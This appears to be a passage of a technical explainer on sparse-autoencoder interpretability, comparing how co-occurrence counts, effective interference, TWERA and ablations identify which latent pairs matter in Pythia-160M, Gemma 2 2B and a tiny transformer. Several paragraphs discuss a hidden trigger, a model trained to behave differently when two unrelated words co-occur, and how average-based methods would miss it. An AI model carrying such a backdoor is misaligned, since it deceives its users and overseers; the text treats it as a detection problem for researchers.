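A pair count measures how often two latents fire together, but not whether firing together affects what the language model computes. If later layers respond to each latent separately, the same two latents could fire on different tokens with the same effect. To find the pairs that matter, researchers can weight the counts by how strongly the latents interact, or remove latents and see how the model's output changes. Results from both methods only partly support the idea that the most frequent pairs are also the most important.

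### What it means for a pair to matter

A pair can matter because it is frequent, because it fires together more often than chance predicts, or because the two latents have a joint effect on the model beyond the sum of their separate effects. To measure a joint effect, we can run the model four times on the same text: with both latents, without latent i, without latent j, and without either. If f is some output of the model, such as its score for a particular next word, the joint effect is

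f(both) − f(without i) − f(without j) + f(neither)

Suppose that each latent adds 1 to a sum s inside the model. The joint effect then depends on how the model uses s:

| Output | Both | Without i | Without j | Neither | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to s | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero until s exceeds 1, then s − 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal to s, up to a maximum of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

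Suppose two latents each add 1 to a sum s when they fire, and a later output depends on s. If the output equals s, both latents affect it, but firing together has no effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. If the output stays at zero until s exceeds 1, it needs both latents. If the output can't rise above 1, either latent is enough, so someone who removed only one latent at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

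A pair can have any one of the three properties without the other two. The next table gives an invented example of each, with counts out of a million tokens:

| Pair | Tokens with each latent | Tokens with both | Chance level | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated dense latents | 100,000 and 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | None |
| A rare latent that usually accompanies a common one | 10,000 and 100 | 80 | 1 | None |
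| Two halves of a hidden trigger | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1 | 1 | Large |

Someone could train a model to behave differently whenever two unrelated words appear together, making the pair a hidden trigger. Ordinary text contains both words only by chance, so neither the pair's co-occurrence count nor any measure of association would single it out.

### Effective interference

The binary activity matrix leaves out how strongly latents fire and which directions they add to the reconstruction. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine both with the co-occurrence rate in a measure they call effective interference:

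I = ρ π M

Here ρ is the overlap of the two decoder directions, which is their cosine similarity when both have length 1. The co-occurrence rate π is the share of tokens on which both latents are active, and M is the average product of their activations on those tokens.

The measure comes from the squared length of the reconstruction. If two latents have activations z_i and z_j, the squared length of their combined contribution is

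z_i² + z_j² + 2ρ z_i z_j

The last term appears only when both latents fire. Effective interference is the average of ρ z_i z_j over all tokens. Costa and Tolooshams call it constructive when it is positive, because the two contributions reinforce each other, and destructive when it is negative. If two latents never fire together, their effective interference is zero, even if their directions are almost the same.

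Because it is an average, the measure can give the same value to very different pairs:

| | Frequent, weak pair | Rare, strong pair |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of directions, ρ | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| Co-occurrence rate, π | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Average activation product, M | 4 | 200 |
| Interaction when both fire, ρM | 0.08 | 80 |
| Effective interference, I | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |

In a million tokens, one pair of latents fires together 10,000 times and a second pair 10 times, but the second pair's interaction is 1,000 times as strong each time, so the total interaction is the same for both. If the two latents in each pair are equally active, overlap adds 2% to the squared length of the first pair's combined contribution and 40% to the second's. Costa and Tolooshams therefore keep the three factors as a profile of each pair, along with their product.

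Effective interference also doesn't account for how often latents would fire together by chance. If the latents in the frequent pair each fire on 10% of tokens and those in the rare pair each fire on 0.01%, the frequent pair fires together exactly as often as it would if its latents were independent, while the rare pair fires together 1,000 times as often.

We can relate the measure to the joint effect defined above. If f is half the squared length of the reconstruction, the four-run formula gives exactly ρ z_i z_j. For another smooth output, and for small activations, the joint effect is approximately

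z_i z_j (d_iᵀ H d_j)

where d_i and d_j are the decoder directions and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation vector. Effective interference therefore treats H as the identity matrix, which real outputs have no reason to match. Two latents at right angles have zero effective interference, but a later layer may still need both of them. Two latents with overlapping directions have no joint effect on an output that is simply a weighted sum of the vector's entries.

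### Measurements on Pythia-160M

Costa and Tolooshams trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Each had 16,384 latents, with a target of 40 active per token. They trained each autoencoder on 200 million tokens and measured interference on another 2 million.

For each type, they also varied how freely the encoder could differ from the decoder. In the strictest version, the encoder used the decoder's directions unchanged and had no bias. Overlap between two latents' directions then causes errors whenever both latents fire. Suppose two latents should each have an activation of 2 and their directions overlap by 0.3. The encoder gives each a score of 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6, because each latent also picks up part of the other's contribution. Training can correct this by turning the two directions toward a right angle.

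This pressure acts directly only on tokens where both latents fire, so it should mainly separate pairs that often fire together. Costa and Tolooshams proved this for one small training step with two active latents, and the trained autoencoders showed the same pattern. In the strictest version, the pairs with the highest values of πM had nearly perpendicular directions. But overlap across the whole dictionary rose during training, while effective interference fell from an early peak.

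An encoder with more freedom can correct the error in other ways. In the example, it could subtract a bias of 0.6, multiply the score by about 0.77, or use a separate encoder direction that responds to only one latent's contribution. Each of these corrections lets two latents that often fire together keep overlapping directions. When Costa and Tolooshams gave the encoder a bias, a variable scale or its own directions, some of the pairs with high πM developed positive overlap.

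Interference was greatest when the encoder had its own directions, which is the usual design. The absolute values of the interactions then added up to about 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length, but positive and negative interactions partly cancelled, leaving a net amount of about 15–25%. A token with 40 active latents has 780 pairs, so the average pair accounts for less than 0.1% of the squared length. Costa and Tolooshams report only totals, so we can't tell whether a few pairs contribute most of the interference.

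Reconstruction improved despite greater interference. In the TopK autoencoders, the share of variance left unexplained fell from 11.8% in the strictest version to 8.3% in the version with separate encoder directions. The other three types also improved.

With the dictionary size fixed, raising k in TopK autoencoders, and therefore L0, increased the average co-occurrence rate but lowered the average activation product. Net interference had no consistent trend. Latents in a denser autoencoder therefore fire together more often, but their activations may be weaker when they do.

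Costa and Tolooshams also found substantial interference in independently trained autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, generally more than in their own, but most of their controlled comparisons used a single random seed. They caution that the measure describes how latents combine in the reconstruction and does not establish causal relevance or an effect on the model's behaviour. Absorption can also reduce a pair's effective interference to zero even though the underlying features occur together.

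### Removing and amplifying groups of latents

To test for an effect on behaviour, researchers can change the latents and run the rest of the model. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, did this with groups of latents from different layers of Gemma 2 2B. They used Gemma Scope autoencoders with 16,384 latents per layer and three kinds of question, all of which the model answered correctly:

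- **Country facts:** the capital, currency or language of 10 countries.
- **Word translation:** the Spanish, French or German for 11 English words.
- **Verb transformation:** the synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form or first letter of 8 verbs.

A typical prompt listed the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, followed by a request for China's. Deng and colleagues selected the five most active latents in each layer for every token of a prompt. They linked two latents in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9. They then discarded latents active on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus and treated each connected set of the remaining latents as a group.

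For most prompts, removing two or three of the groups changed the model's predictions much more than removing any other. After the prompt about China's capital, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. When Deng and colleagues removed the China group, the most likely answers became other capitals, led by Madrid at 39%. When they removed the group for capitals, "Beijing" fell to 6.4% and "China" rose to 6.7%.

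They then tried to make the model answer a different question. For example, to replace China with Nigeria, they set the China group's activations to zero and raised the Nigeria group's. They counted a trial as successful if the model gave the correct answer to the new question. The test prompts had different wording from those they had used to find the groups.

| Task | New country, word or verb | New type of question | Both |
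|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The verb results were poor partly because changing only the question type never made the model give a correct synonym, antonym or past tense. When Deng and colleagues also changed the verb, the success rate was 2% for synonyms and still about 0% for antonyms and past tenses. They suggest that attention heads may represent such broad relationships better than groups of latents do.

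For country facts, changing both parts of the question succeeded about as often as we would expect if the two changes worked independently (96% of 93% is 89%). This gives no sign of a joint effect between the groups, but a joint effect that changed the model's scores without changing its answer would not show up in the success rate.

Deng and colleagues also tried changing only the most influential latent for each country and type of fact. This succeeded in 83% of trials for a new country, 83% for a new type of fact and 75% for both, which is 10 to 15 percentage points lower than with whole groups. Changing a group also changes more latents, so the comparison doesn't show that firing together makes a group effective. A stricter control would use equally large sets of influential latents that don't fire together.

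A second check tested whether removing a group lowered accuracy on unrelated questions. With country-fact groups removed, the model still answered other country questions and verb questions with 100% accuracy, and translation questions with 93%. The verb groups were less specific, and removing them lowered accuracy to 73% on country facts, 64% on translation and 63% on other verb questions.

Deng and colleagues also used judgement to select groups. For country facts, they looked at how removing each group changed the predictions and chose the groups with the clearest effects. For the other tasks, they combined several groups. They expect a simple algorithm could replace these choices.

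These groups come from a handful of prompts, so they don't show how often latents fire together across a corpus. If two latents fire on the same single token of a prompt and on no others, their activations have a correlation of exactly 1. Latents that fire only on "China" in a prompt would therefore be linked, even if they rarely fire together in other text. The groups for China were identical in prompts about its capital and its currency, but those prompts named the same country and had a similar format. Measuring the groups' latents over a large corpus would show whether they also fire together in other contexts.

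### Discounting connections between latents that seldom fire together

Co-occurrence counts can also help researchers trace how latents in one layer affect those in later layers. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single vector. The virtual weight V_ij is the strength of the direct connection from transcoder latent i to latent j in a later layer. It is the inner product of latent i's decoder direction and latent j's encoder direction, so each unit of latent i's activation adds V_ij to latent j's score.

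Virtual weights can be misleading because thousands or millions of latents share the same few hundred or thousand dimensions. Two latents may have a large virtual weight only because their directions happen to overlap. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) recalls that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the latents they connected never fired together.

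Their team at Anthropic had earlier dealt with this by multiplying each virtual weight by a co-occurrence statistic. The simpler version, expected residual attribution, multiplies V_ij by the average activation of latent i, counting it as zero on tokens where latent j is off. The other version, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), gives more weight to tokens on which latent j is strongly active:

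TWERA_ij = V_ij × E[z_i z_j] / E[z_j]

The numerator E[z_i z_j] equals πM, which also appears in effective interference. Dividing by E[z_j] keeps the formula from shrinking a connection's weight just because the later latent rarely fires. If latent j fires once in a million tokens and latent i always has an activation of 4 when j fires, the virtual weight is multiplied by 4.

Suppose that three earlier latents connect to the same later latent, which has the same activation whenever it fires:

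| Earlier latent | Virtual weight | Share of the later latent's activations it accompanies | Its activation when both fire | TWERA | Contribution when both fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires with it | 3 | 0% | – | 0 | – |
| Often fires with it | 0.5 | 50% | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Seldom fires with it | 3 | 0.1% | 4 | 0.012 | 12 |

TWERA removes the connection that is never used and ranks the frequent one first, far above the rare one, although the rare one contributes six times as much when both latents fire.

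TWERA also misses some connections that the model depends on. If one latent reliably keeps another from firing, the two never fire together, so their TWERA is zero. A high TWERA also can't be evidence that frequent pairs matter, because the co-occurrence rate is part of the formula.

### Measuring the effect of each connection

Turner and colleagues measured the importance of connections more directly, in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 latents for the model's MLP layer and rewrote the model as 331 million virtual weights. These weights connect tokens, positions, latents and the scores for possible next tokens, so most do not connect two latents.

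A connection's effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it changes the model's predicted probabilities, whether for better or worse. Its helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss. Both are averages over a large body of text, measured in nats. If removing a connection raises the loss on a token by 1 nat, the probability the model gives the correct token falls by a factor of about 2.7.

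A connection with a large weight can have little effect on the model's output. For example, the largest direct connection from the capitalised token "IN", as in "ACETYLCHOLINE", to a next-token score raises the score for "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training text. The model's other connections usually override this one, and it is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN".

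Removing the least effective 70% of all connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, from about 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Turner and colleagues also measured helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 connections over a billion tokens, and estimated from it that 2.43% of connections provide 90% of the total benefit and 13.6% provide 99%.

Most of the benefit thus comes from a small share of the connections, but 2.43% of 331 million is still about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Going from 90% to 99% of the benefit takes more than five times as many connections. The totals come from measuring connections one at a time, and Turner and colleagues expect removing many together to have additional effects.

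### The case for frequent pairs

If importance means total effect over ordinary text, there is good reason to expect that a small set of frequent pairs covers most of the co-occurrences that matter. In the earlier example with 164 dense latents, 2% of the dictionary's pairs accounted for 64% of co-occurrences.

Training also favours frequent situations, because it lowers the average loss. An improvement of 0.01 nats on one token in ten lowers the average loss as much as an improvement of 1 nat on one token in a thousand. Turner and colleagues found that the most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, and that in each family of connections the most effective helpful one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. We would expect this if training first corrects errors with a large average effect.

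Dense latents seem to affect what the model computes. In preliminary experiments, Deng and colleagues found that removing latents with high activation frequencies made the model's output incoherent. This doesn't show that pairs of dense latents have joint effects, because removing each latent separately could also harm the output.

None of this evidence shows that the total effect is concentrated in frequent pairs. Turner and colleagues ranked connections by average effect, not by frequency, so the top 2.43% could include rare connections with strong effects. Differences in the average effect per co-occurrence could also easily change which pairs contribute most. In the example with 164 dense latents, an average token has 537 pairs with a dense latent and 303 without one. If the average joint effect of pairs without a dense latent were 1.8 times that of pairs with one, they would contribute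 more in total.

### The case against relying on averages

Even if frequent pairs account for most of the total effect, averaging over all tokens gives little weight to rare pairs with large effects. Suppose one connection improves the loss by 5 nats, raising the correct token's probability nearly 150-fold, but is used on only one token in 100 million. Its average improvement is 0.00000005 nats per token. Another connection that improves the loss by 0.001 nats on one token in a thousand has an average 20 times as high. A researcher who kept only the connections with the highest averages could discard the first one, even though it changes the model's prediction far more when it is used.

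This matters most to someone looking for rare behaviour, such as the hidden trigger. A list of connections that reproduces 99% of a model's average performance could omit the trigger, because it would barely affect the average.

Averaging activation and effect separately can also fail, as *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows for single latents.

 *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* splits the average effect of removing a latent into two parts. One is the product of the latent's average activation and the output's average sensitivity to it. The other is their covariance, which is large if the latent tends to fire where the output is most sensitive. The size of the covariance part relative to the product is

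|corr(z, Γ)| × CV(z) × CV(Γ)

where z is the activation, Γ is the sensitivity, and CV is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. If a latent is active on 0.25% of tokens, always at the same strength, its CV is about 20. If the sensitivity has a CV of 1, a correlation of only 0.1 makes the covariance part twice as large as the product.

The same arithmetic applies to the product of two latents' activations, which is non-zero even less often. If the two fire together on 6 tokens in a million, again at constant strength, the product's CV is about 400. A correlation of 0.01 would then make the covariance part four times as large as the product of the averages. Multiplying the average activation product by an average sensitivity could therefore miss most of the pair's effect.

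The experiments by Deng and colleagues are also evidence against the strong claim. They discarded every latent active on more than 1% of tokens, so no pair in their groups can fire together on more than 1% of tokens in a similar corpus. The groups still controlled the answer to most questions about countries. Pairs that fire together much less often can determine the content of the text, though frequent pairs may be necessary for it to be fluent.

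### A measurement that could settle the question

To decide between these positions, researchers would need to measure joint effects for pairs with very different co-occurrence rates. They could sort pairs into six bands, each covering a tenfold range, from pairs that fire together on one token in a million to pairs that do so on most tokens. They would then draw 100 random pairs from each band and, for each pair, 100 tokens on which both latents fire. At four runs per token, the experiment would take 240,000 runs. A corpus of 100 million tokens would contain enough of these tokens even for the rarest band.

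For each token, they would calculate the joint effect on the model's next-token scores and record its size but not its sign. Otherwise, positive and negative effects could cancel, since Turner and colleagues found that a single connection typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. As a control, they would repeat the test with random directions of matching size and overlap, because any two changes to a non-linear model can have some joint effect.

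Multiplying each band's average joint effect by its number of co-occurrences would show how the total effect divides between frequent and rare pairs. The individual results would show which bands contain the largest effects. If the strong claim is right, the frequent bands contain most of the total effect and most of the largest individual effects. If they contain most of the total but few of the largest effects, frequent pairs would be enough to approximate the model's average behaviour but not to find its rare failures.

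This test can't cover pairs that never fire together in the corpus. Researchers could activate such a pair by adding both latents' directions to the activation vector, but the model might never produce the resulting vector from real text.
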